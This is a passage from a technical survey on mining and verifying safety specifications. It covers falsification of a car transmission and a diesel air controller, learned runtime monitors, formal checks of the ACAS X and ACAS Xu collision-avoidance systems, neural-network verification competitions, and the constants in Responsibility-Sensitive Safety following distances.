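The combined requirement, that both limits always hold, has a margin of −358, the smaller of the two numbers. The vehicle's speed is proportionally much further past its limit, but engine speed determines the combined margin because revolutions per minute come in larger numbers than miles per hour. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) acknowledge this problem in a journal version of the paper. Their tool Breach lets users correct for it by giving each part of a formula a weight, but somebody has to choose and justify the weights.

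Mining can also show that two limits trade off. One template stated that the car cannot reach 100 mph within τ seconds while the engine stays below π rpm. When the program prioritized time, it found that the car needed about 12.2 seconds, with engine speed effectively unrestricted. When it prioritized engine speed, the car could stay below 3,278 rpm but took about 50 seconds. A designer who tunes the gear shifts by feel picks some point between these two, perhaps without knowing about the trade-off.

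### A wrong value in a diesel engine controller

The 2013 paper also describes an industrial case, an experimental controller for the air supply of a diesel engine. The model had more than 4,000 blocks. Its inputs were the fuel injection rate and the engine speed, and its output was the air pressure in the intake manifold.

The designers wanted to know how high the pressure could rise after a sudden change in fuel injection. The search refuted seven proposed limits on this overshoot and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations over 13 hours.

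Jin and colleagues then looked for the settling time, the point after which the pressure stays close to its target. The template was always[τ, ∞) (|x| < π), where x is the difference between the pressure and its target, and both τ and π were unknown. The designers cared most about a short settling time, as long as the remaining error was within 10 percent of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, the loop stopped with a τ close to the end of the simulation and an error still above that tolerance, because the search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating and never settled.

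The oscillation was unexpected, and the designers confirmed that it was a real bug. One incorrect value had caused it, in a lookup table that stores values the controller would otherwise have to calculate while running. The designers corrected the fault and simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. A much longer search of the new version, with 100,828 simulations, found no such oscillation.

An engineer searching for the bug directly would have had to describe the oscillation in advance, including how large it is, how fast, and when it starts. Asking when the pressure settles didn't require that description, but it did require the 10 percent tolerance. Without the tolerance, the two mined values would have described the controller without being evidence of a fault. The case therefore supports the claim that writing a specification exposes problems, even when the specification is only a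 template and a tolerance.

Its support for the claim about timing is weaker. Simulation revealed the bug while the controller was still experimental, but Jin and colleagues do not report how long the designers had already been tuning the model or whether their usual tests would have caught the oscillation later. The controller was also engineered rather than learned.

### Violations that the search misses

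A counterexample proves that the model can violate a limit, but a failed search doesn't prove that it can't. Jin and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for such systems in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. As a result, the method in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, 2015) can guarantee that a system violates a given value, but never that it satisfies one. Mining showed that the transmission model can reach about 155 mph, but didn't rule out higher speeds. The number has independent support, because the top speed comes from holding the throttle fully open.

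Another requirement on the same model had no such check. Jin and colleagues wanted the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear after shifting into it, since rapid shifting makes for a jerky ride. The answer depended heavily on the search:

| Paper | Search | Shortest time found in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | S-TaLiRo | 1.79 s |
| 2013 | Breach | about 0.1 s |
| 2015 | Breach, 5 starting points | 1.05 s |
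| 2015 | Breach, 100 starting points | 0.137 s |
| 2015 | Breach, 1,000 starting points | 0.059 s |

If the design had required at least one second in each gear, an engineer using S-TaLiRo would have concluded that the model met the limit comfortably, or just met it if they had used Breach with five starting points. But the model could violate the limit by more than 0.9 seconds, and the table does not show that 0.059 is the true minimum. The 2013 comparison is not quite a fair test of the two tools, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, because only Breach let them restrict the inputs in a way that helped the search.

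Speed changes smoothly, so pushing the throttle slightly harder lowers the margin slightly, and the search can use that change to choose its next input. But gears are whole numbers, so small changes to the inputs usually leave the margin unchanged and the search gets stuck. Breach did better when Jin and colleagues switched off its step-by-step improvement and let it sample inputs at random.

The same caution applies to some of their reassuring results. The rapid shift they found went from first gear through second to third. They write that they verified that a worse pattern, from first to second and straight back to first, was not possible. If they checked this with the same kind of search, the result shows only that they did not find the worse pattern.

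The mined limit also applies only to the kind of input used in the search. Engineers describe each input with a few parameters, such as the height and timing of a step in the throttle, and they keep the inputs simple because more parameters make the search slower. In the 2015 experiments on top speed, going from two parameters to four raised the number of simulations from 1,482 to 2,362.

Newer tools can still miss violations. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares how often different tools find a known violation in ten attempts. In one hard case, about the gap between the last two of five cars in a row, one tool succeeded all ten times, while four others succeeded seven, four, two and one times. A single run of the least successful tool would probably have found no violation.

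An annual competition for such tools still uses the transmission model. Its requirements include staying in each gear for at least 2.5 seconds (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). For two of the four gears, the developers of one entrant, ATheNA, gave the robustness margin zero weight and guided the search entirely by a score they had written by hand after studying the model.

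The competition also includes neural networks that control a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. Falsification suits them because it only needs to run the system, not analyse its inner workings. Kind2, by contrast, returned no answers for the small neural network in the Lockheed Martin problems. However, falsification can only show that a learned system violates a limit. Proving that the system stays within the limit requires checking every relevant situation.

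### What a mined limit cannot decide

Even a perfect search would show only what the system does. If the transmission team adopted 155 mph as its specification, the model would pass, hiding its violation of the 120 mph limit. The fourth version of the roll requirement had the same flaw, since it matched the autopilot's behaviour by dropping the 30-degree limit.

Some uses of mining come close to this. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos say that engineers who cannot change a design should update the guarantees they give for it. This is honest if the people who receive the new guarantee can reject it, but risky if the engineers replace a limit that somebody needed without saying so. Jin and colleagues suggest checking later versions of a model against mined limits. This would detect a revision that raised the top speed from 155 to 170 mph, but it would not show that 155 mph was already too fast.

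Mining is most useful when the team first states the limit it needs, then mines the limit the system keeps and calculates the difference. Heuristic tuning doesn't allow this comparison because it provides neither limit.

### Learned monitors and learned specifications

A margin is easy to calculate after a run but harder to calculate during one. The margin of "always safe for the next five seconds" depends on signal values that do not exist yet, as *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) notes. Safety requirements also often refer to quantities that the system cannot measure directly. A live monitor therefore has to predict from sensor data whether the requirement is met.

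Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, trained monitors to predict whether runs of two simulated cars that steer by camera would be safe. One car had to change lanes before hitting traffic cones, and the other had to follow another car at a distance of 5 to 15 metres. In the car-following task, the true distance is available in the simulator but not to the car. The researchers used it to label 2,000 runs as safe or unsafe, then mined signal temporal logic (STL) formulas over things the car can observe, such as the number of black pixels in the image. Each monitor combined ten formulas by adding up their margins, so a formula far from its threshold counted for more than one close to it. The monitor had to classify each run 100 simulation steps before it ended.

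The table compares the monitor's accuracy and F1 score with those of three earlier methods.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Nesterini and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Following a car | Three earlier methods | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Avoiding cones | Nesterini and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Avoiding cones | Three earlier methods | 0.94 | 0 to 0.08 |

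On the following task, the new monitor caught 53 of 69 unsafe runs on average, while the earlier methods caught between none and two. On the cone task, the earlier methods were nearly useless but had slightly higher accuracy than the new monitor. Only about 5 percent of those runs were unsafe, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is right about 95 percent of the time. One of the earlier methods produced the formula "true", which every run satisfies.

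Nesterini and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method minimised. The earlier methods minimised the overall share of errors, while the new one added a heavy penalty whenever a formula misclassified more than 70 percent of either the safe runs or the unsafe runs. This is good evidence that optimising an average can hide a failure that an explicit limit, even one as lax as 70 percent, rules out.

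The monitor still missed 16 of the 69 unsafe runs, and all the data came from simulation. Mining took about 16 hours on the car-following task, compared with less than two for the earlier methods. One mined formula required the number of black pixels to stay below 37.6 from some point after step 321. The formula is easy to read, which makes its weakness easy to see. The car in front was black, so the threshold would probably mean little behind a white one.

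The monitor *ProbGuard* (2025) warned in advance of every traffic-law violation in its simulated driving tests. A monitor that warned constantly would do the same, so detection rates should be read alongside false-alarm rates. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) predict robustness margins from camera images in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, with a statistical guarantee that held on real driving data from Waymo. Their monitor does not need retraining when the requirement changes, as long as the new formula uses the same building blocks. A simpler variant, which predicts only current values and assembles the history from them, becomes overly cautious when a requirement spans a long time.

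STL can also describe a language model's confidence. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) split each answer into reasoning steps and took the average probability that the model gave to its own words in each step. They then mined this signal for formulas that separate right answers from wrong ones. The formulas typical of wrong answers were similar across different kinds of task, but their best thresholds varied considerably from question to question, so even a carefully tuned single threshold would be wrong for many questions. Mao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to set the thresholds for each question, and the resulting confidence scores were better calibrated than those of the methods they compared. However, these thresholds come from a learned system, and nobody has stated what they should be.

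Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, go further and generate whole specifications for neural networks from data. Their program divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives the range in which the output should lie for each box. They compared the generated rules with handwritten ones for a network that predicts data throughput from four earlier measurements. The handwritten rules were correct for 90 percent of the data points they covered, but they covered only 39 percent of the data by the paper's measure. The generated rules covered almost all of the data but were correct for only 72 percent of it. Checking a small network against the generated rules turned up a counterexample in which throughput had been rising steadily and the network predicted a sharp fall. The handwritten set already included a rule that steady rises should continue, so it might have caught this too.

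The same dataset trained the network and produced the rules, so the rules cannot reveal an error in the data. *AutoSpec* certifies a minimum accuracy for each rule but counts every data point outside the rule's box as correct, so a rule that covers 1 percent of the data and is wrong about every point it covers would score 99 percent. On a task with 4,096 inputs, the generated rules were wrong for more than half of the data points they covered, but every rule still met its certified accuracy.

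## Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance policy against proven safe regions

A specification for aircraft collision avoidance can come from the physics of flight instead of from the system's own data. In the mid-2010s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory derived such a specification for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for airliners. They then compared it with the system's stored advice for hundreds of billions of situations.

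### How ACAS X chooses its advice

When another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot of its own aircraft (the ownship) an instruction called an advisory, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". If the pilot does not need to act, the output is "clear of conflict".

The designers of TCAS, an older system that dates from the late 1970s, based its advice on the geometry of flight paths. The designers of ACAS X instead used a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities and earns a reward. A near collision earns a large negative reward and an alert a small negative one. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the equation behind the scores:

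Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in situation s, R is the reward, and T is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The last term is the best score available in s′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. A computer applies the equation repeatedly until the scores settle, then stores them in a table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between table entries and picks the advisory with the highest score. ACAS X counts as a learned system, even without a neural network, because its table comes from optimisation rather than handwritten rules.

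The two penalties imply a threshold for alerting, much as the penalties for false alarms and misses did for the harm alarm. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert, and ignore later decisions. An alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If pilots complain about needless alerts and the designers raise the alert penalty to 5, the threshold becomes 1 in 2,000. The penalties don't specify how much risk is acceptable, or in which situations the system must never give advice that leads to a near collision, so the designers can change them without anyone deciding those questions.

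### Deriving a safe region

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision.

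Proving that a region is safe requires assumptions about both aircraft. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the ownship doesn't turn. The ACAS X design assumes that a pilot starts to comply with a first advisory within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity (g/4). For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, the figures are 3 seconds and g/3.

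The advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, shows how the method works. Suppose both aircraft are flying level and head-on, closing at 500 feet per second, and the pilot reacts at once. At g/4, the ownship needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate and gains 39 feet in that time. From then on, its height gain in feet after t seconds is at least

25t − 39

If the aircraft start r feet apart, they come within 500 feet horizontally after (r − 500)/500 seconds. By that time the ownship must be more than 100 feet above the intruder. If both start at the same height, the ownship is 25t − 39 feet above the intruder after t seconds, so t must exceed about 5.6 seconds. The safe region therefore begins at a distance of about 3,280 feet. If the intruder starts 50 feet higher, the region begins 1,000 feet further out. An intruder above the ownship's climbing path is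 outside the region even if the slowest permitted climb would miss it, because the pilot may climb faster.

A slower pilot changes the result considerably. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and may accelerate downwards at up to g/3 in the meantime, the ownship takes 17 seconds in the worst case to get 100 feet above its starting height, and the safe region begins at about 9,000 feet. An engineer who disagrees with the assumed 3 seconds can put in another number and calculate how early the alert has to come. The penalties in the decision process don't allow such a direct calculation.

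Jeannin and colleagues derived the regions with variables in place of these numbers, so the same formulas cover other delays and accelerations. They proved that no near collision can occur if the aircraft start in the safe region for the current advisory and ACAS X issues a new advisory only when they are in the safe region for that new advisory. This holds however often the advice changes and for every response that complies with it. They checked the proof by machine with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions.

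The researchers described each region in two ways. One description refers to every future moment, which made the safety proof easier. The other uses inequalities on the present positions and speeds, like the calculation above. They proved that the two are equivalent, so a computer can use simple arithmetic to check whether an advisory is in its safe region, without simulating what happens next.

### Comparing the stored advice with the safe regions

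The ACAS X table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, direction, speed, height and previous advisory. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked them in about 8 days on ten computers with 48 cores each.

No advisory can prevent a near collision if the aircraft are already too close. The researchers therefore counted a state as a counterexample only if the advisory in the table was not provably safe and another was. In the 2015 paper, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3 percent of all states) with a pilot delay of 3 seconds, and 15.6 billion (2.4 percent) with no delay. The remaining states, about 97.7 percent, include some in which no advisory is provably safe, so not all of them are safe.

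The share also depends on which states one counts. The 2016 paper limits this check to the 196 billion states in which the previous output was "clear of conflict". It again reports about 15 billion counterexamples, or between 7 and 8 percent of that smaller total. Neither percentage is the chance of bad advice in an actual encounter, because the table has more entries where the danger is greater and includes speeds that aircraft seldom reach.

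The next table gives the 2016 results, in billions of states, for a pilot who may accelerate at up to g/3 before complying.

| Pilot delay | Counterexamples | No provably safe advisory | Sum of the two | Counterexamples if later advice may correct the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.43 | 10.42 | 25.85 | 0.35 |
| 1 second | 15.02 | 10.88 | 25.90 | 0.14 |
| 3 seconds | 14.95 | 11.59 | 26.54 | 0.28 |
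| 5 seconds | 15.14 | 12.36 | 27.50 | 0.54 |

A delay of up to 3 seconds lowers the number of counterexamples, but this doesn't show that slower pilots are safer. Jeannin and colleagues explain that ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, so its first advisory may fail the check even though the system can still resolve the encounter. The count also falls because a state is a counterexample only if it has a provably safe alternative, and more states lose their last one as the delay grows. The two columns added together give the number of states where the table's advice is not provably safe, and this total rises with each increase in delay.

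The results also depend on how much acceleration is allowed before the pilot complies. With a 5-second delay, raising this limit from almost zero to g/2 increased the counterexamples from 14.79 to 15.33 billion and the states without a provably safe advisory from 10.96 to 13.46 billion. Jeannin and colleagues note that a pilot accelerating at g/2 while ignoring the advisory may be unrealistic.

The last column uses a more lenient condition, under which an advisory is acceptable if a follow-up can still prevent the near collision. The researchers proved a second theorem for this condition because the complete ACAS X system resolved many of the counterexamples they tested by issuing another advisory a little later. Across all the delays and accelerations they tried, between 32 and 899 million counterexamples remained. In these states, the table's advice may lead to a point where no later advisory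 can be shown to help.

### What the counterexamples revealed

In one encounter from the 2015 paper, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. If both carry on, they pass more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. The ownship levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and 22 seconds after the start the intruder is within 67 feet of its height. Following the advisory therefore creates a near collision. The researchers inspected the table and found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. The developers then began to improve that estimate.

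In another case, the intruder is 650 feet away and 150 feet higher, the aircraft are closing at only 10 feet per second, and ACAS X again advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot climbs faster for 3 seconds before complying, the two aircraft can end up at the same altitude. An advisory to keep climbing would have reduced the risk.

In two more encounters, ACAS X gives no advisory when it should. In the first, the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet higher, and is descending fast. An immediate instruction to descend would keep the aircraft apart, but waiting one second could allow a near collision. This case is marginal, because the vertical separation falls to 99.84 feet, just under the 100-foot limit. In the second, the aircraft are closing at 2,350 feet per second and the ownship is climbing at 10,000 feet per minute, twice the usual maximum. If the system waits a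 second and the pilot then takes three more to respond, it is too late to avoid the intruder.

The more lenient check also found advice that no follow-up could correct. In an example from the 2016 paper, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart, and ACAS X tells the pilot to maintain the descent. The ownship is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest descent advisory is for only 2,500. That increase is not enough to get clear, but an instruction to climb would have worked.

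This is strong evidence that an explicit limit can expose faults in an optimised policy, but the evidence that it does so earlier is more mixed. The researchers analysed version 13 of a system still under development, so the designers had time to act on the results. However, the 2016 paper describes another encounter in which a "do not climb" advisory causes a near collision, and reports that the development team had independently found this behaviour through simulation.

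The developers also received sets of test encounters built from the counterexamples, and they discussed with Jeannin and colleagues how to put the safe regions into ACAS X itself. One option was to add a prohibitive penalty for any advisory outside its safe region. Jeannin and colleagues point out that this leaves the size of the penalty unspecified, so someone would have to choose it, as with hand-set penalties in training. A second option was to check each advisory in flight and replace it if it was outside its region. This would avoid the need to choose a penalty but add a component to the system. The third was to include the safe regions among the corrections that ACAS X already makes in flight, for example when the aircraft is close to the ground.

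### Limits of the comparison

A counterexample is not always dangerous, because the safety conditions are stricter than necessary. Jeannin and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying apart, with the intruder above the ownship and exactly 500 feet away horizontally. The formula rejects a climb advisory here, although the ownship could only hit the intruder by accelerating infinitely fast. Some counterexamples are also deliberate, because the designers wanted ACAS X to delay disruptive advice until it was needed.

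The check can also miss dangers. It assumes that the system knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft and that the intruder has no collision-avoidance system. It covers the entries in the table but not the values between them. In the middle of four entries, interpolation can produce an advisory that is not the best one at any of them, so four safe entries don't guarantee safe advice in between. The researchers therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

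The most restrictive assumption is that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relaxed it in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The ownship's pilot wins by avoiding a near collision whatever the intruder does. In one version, the intruder may change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a limit c. The ownship's pilot can still win by accelerating at g/4 + c, which cancels out the intruder's worst manoeuvre. For example, if the intruder can accelerate at g/8, the ownship must be able to accelerate at 3g/8. Another version lets the intruder change the horizontal closing speed.

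The game version of the theorem is weaker than the original in one respect, because it guarantees only that the pilot has at least one response that works, while the original covers every response that complies with the advisory. A pilot who accelerated at only g/4 would comply with the advisory but might not escape an intruder moving the same way.

### The neural-network version

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns to the left or right. Its lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. The networks give an answer for every input in a continuous range, so nobody can check them entry by entry.

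*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that checks such networks. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that output zero for a negative input ("off") and leave a positive input unchanged ("on"). If every unit's state were known, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, but there are 2^300 combinations. Reluplex starts by letting the units break the on/off rule. It looks for an input that violates the requirement, repairs the broken units one by one, and considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only when a unit has needed five repairs. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often determines whether the unit is on or off. After the program had split about a tenth of the units into cases, this narrowing often settled all the rest.

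The researchers tested ten requirements, some of them on many networks and some on only one:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | Violated by 35 networks, proved for 1 |
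| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the output is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the output is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the 1 network tested |
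| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in particular regions, for example "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | Proved for the 1 network tested in each case |

Reluplex took more than four days of computing in total to complete the 41 proofs for the first requirement. General-purpose solvers did far worse even on simpler problems about the networks. Given four hours for each of eight such problems, the best of these solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

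The violations of requirement 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away. The limit was therefore wrong, or at least stricter than necessary.

Requirements can also come from groups of similar inputs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of ACAS Xu inputs. In 125 of them the network always gives the expected advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong answer. The analysis also found inputs where the network advises a strong right turn when no action is needed, and the developers confirmed errors of this kind.

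### From single answers to whole encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer call requirements like the ten in *Reluplex* sanity checks. A network can give sensible advice in every situation these requirements cover and still lead two aircraft into a near collision over the course of a minute. Ruling that out requires analyzing how the aircraft move as well as what the network advises.

Researchers checked the neural networks for VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system inspired by an early version of ACAS X. They divided all possible situations into 653,600 cells and used a verifier called ReluVal to find every advisory the networks could give anywhere in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this step until they found a near collision or no new cells appeared. The method overestimates what can happen, so if it finds no near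 collision, none is possible under the assumptions. ReluVal took 5.5 hours of processor time to run 52.5 million checks.

The proof first assumed that pilots use an average acceleration for each advisory and that the intruder flies level. Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed for increasingly large deviations from that acceleration:

| Allowed deviation (feet per second squared) | Smallest possible vertical separation when the aircraft meet (feet) | Proved safe |
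|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

A deviation of 5 covers every acceleration the design allows for a pilot following a climb or descent advisory. For "clear of conflict", it covers accelerations only up to 8 feet per second squared, while the design allows 10.7. The proof therefore holds for a somewhat narrower range of pilot behaviour than the designers optimised the system for. Without the proof, there would be no number to compare with the design's range. The failure at a deviation of 6 may not be a real danger, since it could come from the overestimation.

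With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the states the method found reachable included near collisions. The networks could reverse their advice from "climb" to "descend" and back while the pilot was still acting on the earlier instruction. With a rule against a second reversal, the method could again prove that the aircraft would avoid near collisions.

In a second system, HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, Julian and Kochenderfer used an explicit safety requirement to find that the penalty for alerts was too high for the guarantee they wanted. The proof held when both aircraft kept exactly to fixed turn rates, but failed when those rates could vary slightly. They reduced the penalty, computed a new table and retrained the networks. The new networks gave more alerts, and the proof then held for turn-rate deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. The guarantee covers only one fixed speed for each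 aircraft, and the proof failed when the two speeds were equal or when the sensors could be wrong by 5 percent.

Random testing can miss failures because it seldom reaches the situations where they occur. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network to avoid an intruder in a simple two-dimensional game. They identified 185,000 critical cells, where the next decision determines whether escape is still guaranteed. The network was provably safe in only 21,400 of these, and more than 90 percent of the others contained a counterexample. Only 9.9 percent of randomly sampled scenarios entered a critical cell, so a developer who tuned the network on random scenarios would have seen few of these failures.

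### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verification of neural networks has advanced considerably since *Reluplex*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools. The problems still include the ten ACAS Xu requirements, posed as 186 questions. Checking them originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. The tools now get 116 seconds per question. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, is largely the work of AI. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

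The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its size indicates what the tools attempt rather than what they can prove, because some of the questions allow changes to only a single pixel. The competition report shows the tools' limits more clearly with six smaller image classifiers, which their developers trained to be easy to verify. The tools had to determine whether any slight change to an image's pixels could alter its classification. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 such questions and ran out of time on 5 percent of them.

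One classifier for small photographs was right on 83.5 percent of the test images, and the tool could prove that 66.0 percent of the images were both correctly classified and safe from such changes. A wider version of the same network was right on 85.4 percent, but the proved share fell to 60.3 percent and the tool ran out of time on 14.3 percent. Even a completed proof depends on how the tool and the network round numbers when a result is very close to the limit.

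Most requirements in these problems concern small changes to an input or ranges of a few measured quantities. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, appear in the contest in reduced form, such as image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. One set of problems, safeNLP, concerns text, including questions that ask a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The verifier checks only this small network, on boxes drawn around the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not apply to phrasings whose numbers fall outside these boxes.

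## Setting the constants in a safe-distance rule for cars

The safe regions for ACAS X depended on numbers its designers had already fixed, such as a pilot delay of 5 seconds. Designers of self-driving cars have few agreed numbers like this. A following car has to allow for how hard the car ahead might brake and how long its own response takes, and people disagree about how cautious those assumptions should be. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, puts the assumptions into a formula, and anyone who uses it has to choose a value for each.

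In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because they thought test mileage could never show that a car was safe enough. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers in the United States. Testing a car against that target would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. RSS instead turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

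### Deriving the following distance

Suppose the front car brakes suddenly. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may be accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too, and both cars stop. The gap is safe if the rear car stops before reaching the front car, even when the front car brakes at the maximum rate assumed in the rule and the rear car brakes only as hard as the rule requires.

| Symbol | Meaning |
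|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time |
| b_min | Weakest braking that the rear car may apply after responding |
| b_max | Hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car |

During the response time the rear car travels v_r ρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + ρa. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Adding up the rear car's two distances and subtracting the front car's stopping distance gives the smallest safe gap:

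d = max(0, v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

The formula takes the maximum with zero because a gap can't be negative. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a = 2 m/s², b_max = 8 m/s², ρ = 1 second and b_min = 4 m/s², the rear car travels 31 m before it brakes and 128 m while braking, or 159 m in all. The front car stops in 56.25 m, so the gap must be at least 102.75 m.

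If the gap shrinks below d, the rear car may accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, the successor to the one used for ACAS X. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that on roads with several lanes, a situation counts as dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too short.

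The rules are also designed not to conflict. Each nearby car limits how fast the self-driving car may accelerate, and staying within the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the rules could conflict if they also required a car to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, since the car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same moment.

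The formula itself is incomplete, however. The original proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, so that the cars are closest once both have stopped. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) shows that the equation needs a special case for collisions that happen earlier. Suppose a self-driving car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a heavy lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², with ρ and a as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car gains 3 m on the lorry in the first second and another 4.5 m before it slows to the lorry's speed, so it needs a gap of at least 7.5 m. Because the proof states its assumption about braking, a reader can find this error by checking the proof.

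### How much the constants matter

The next table shows the safe distance at 30 m/s for two response times and two values of b_min, with the other constants unchanged.

| Response time | b_min = 4 m/s² | b_min = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 102.75 m | 60 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 79 m | 39 m |

None of these values is absurd, yet the longest distance is more than two and a half times the shortest. The familiar two-second gap comes to 60 m at this speed, which matches a response time of one second and braking of 6 m/s². A driver who keeps that gap is making assumptions like these without having to think about them. The formula doesn't determine which distance is right, but a team that adopts 39 m has to state openly that it assumes a half-second response and fairly hard braking, and others can dispute both.

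b_max is the hardest constant to choose, because the rear car cannot measure how hard the front car is able to brake. A higher value makes the assumption safer but the driving more cautious. If b_max is infinite, the rule treats every car ahead as stationary, and the distances of 102.75 m and 39 m grow to 159 m and 95 m. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same point with a race car. If the rule had to cover the best brakes on the road, self-driving cars would keep extremely long gaps behind every car.

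Setting the front car's assumed maximum braking too low can instead lead to a collision. Suppose the rule assumes a maximum of 8 m/s² and the rear car keeps the required 39 m. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car is 11 m short in the worst case and hits it at about 42 km/h. The rear car has obeyed the rule throughout, and the proof is still correct, but its assumption about the front car's braking was false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these constants, because the constants determine what one road user may assume about another.

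### Constants taken from traffic

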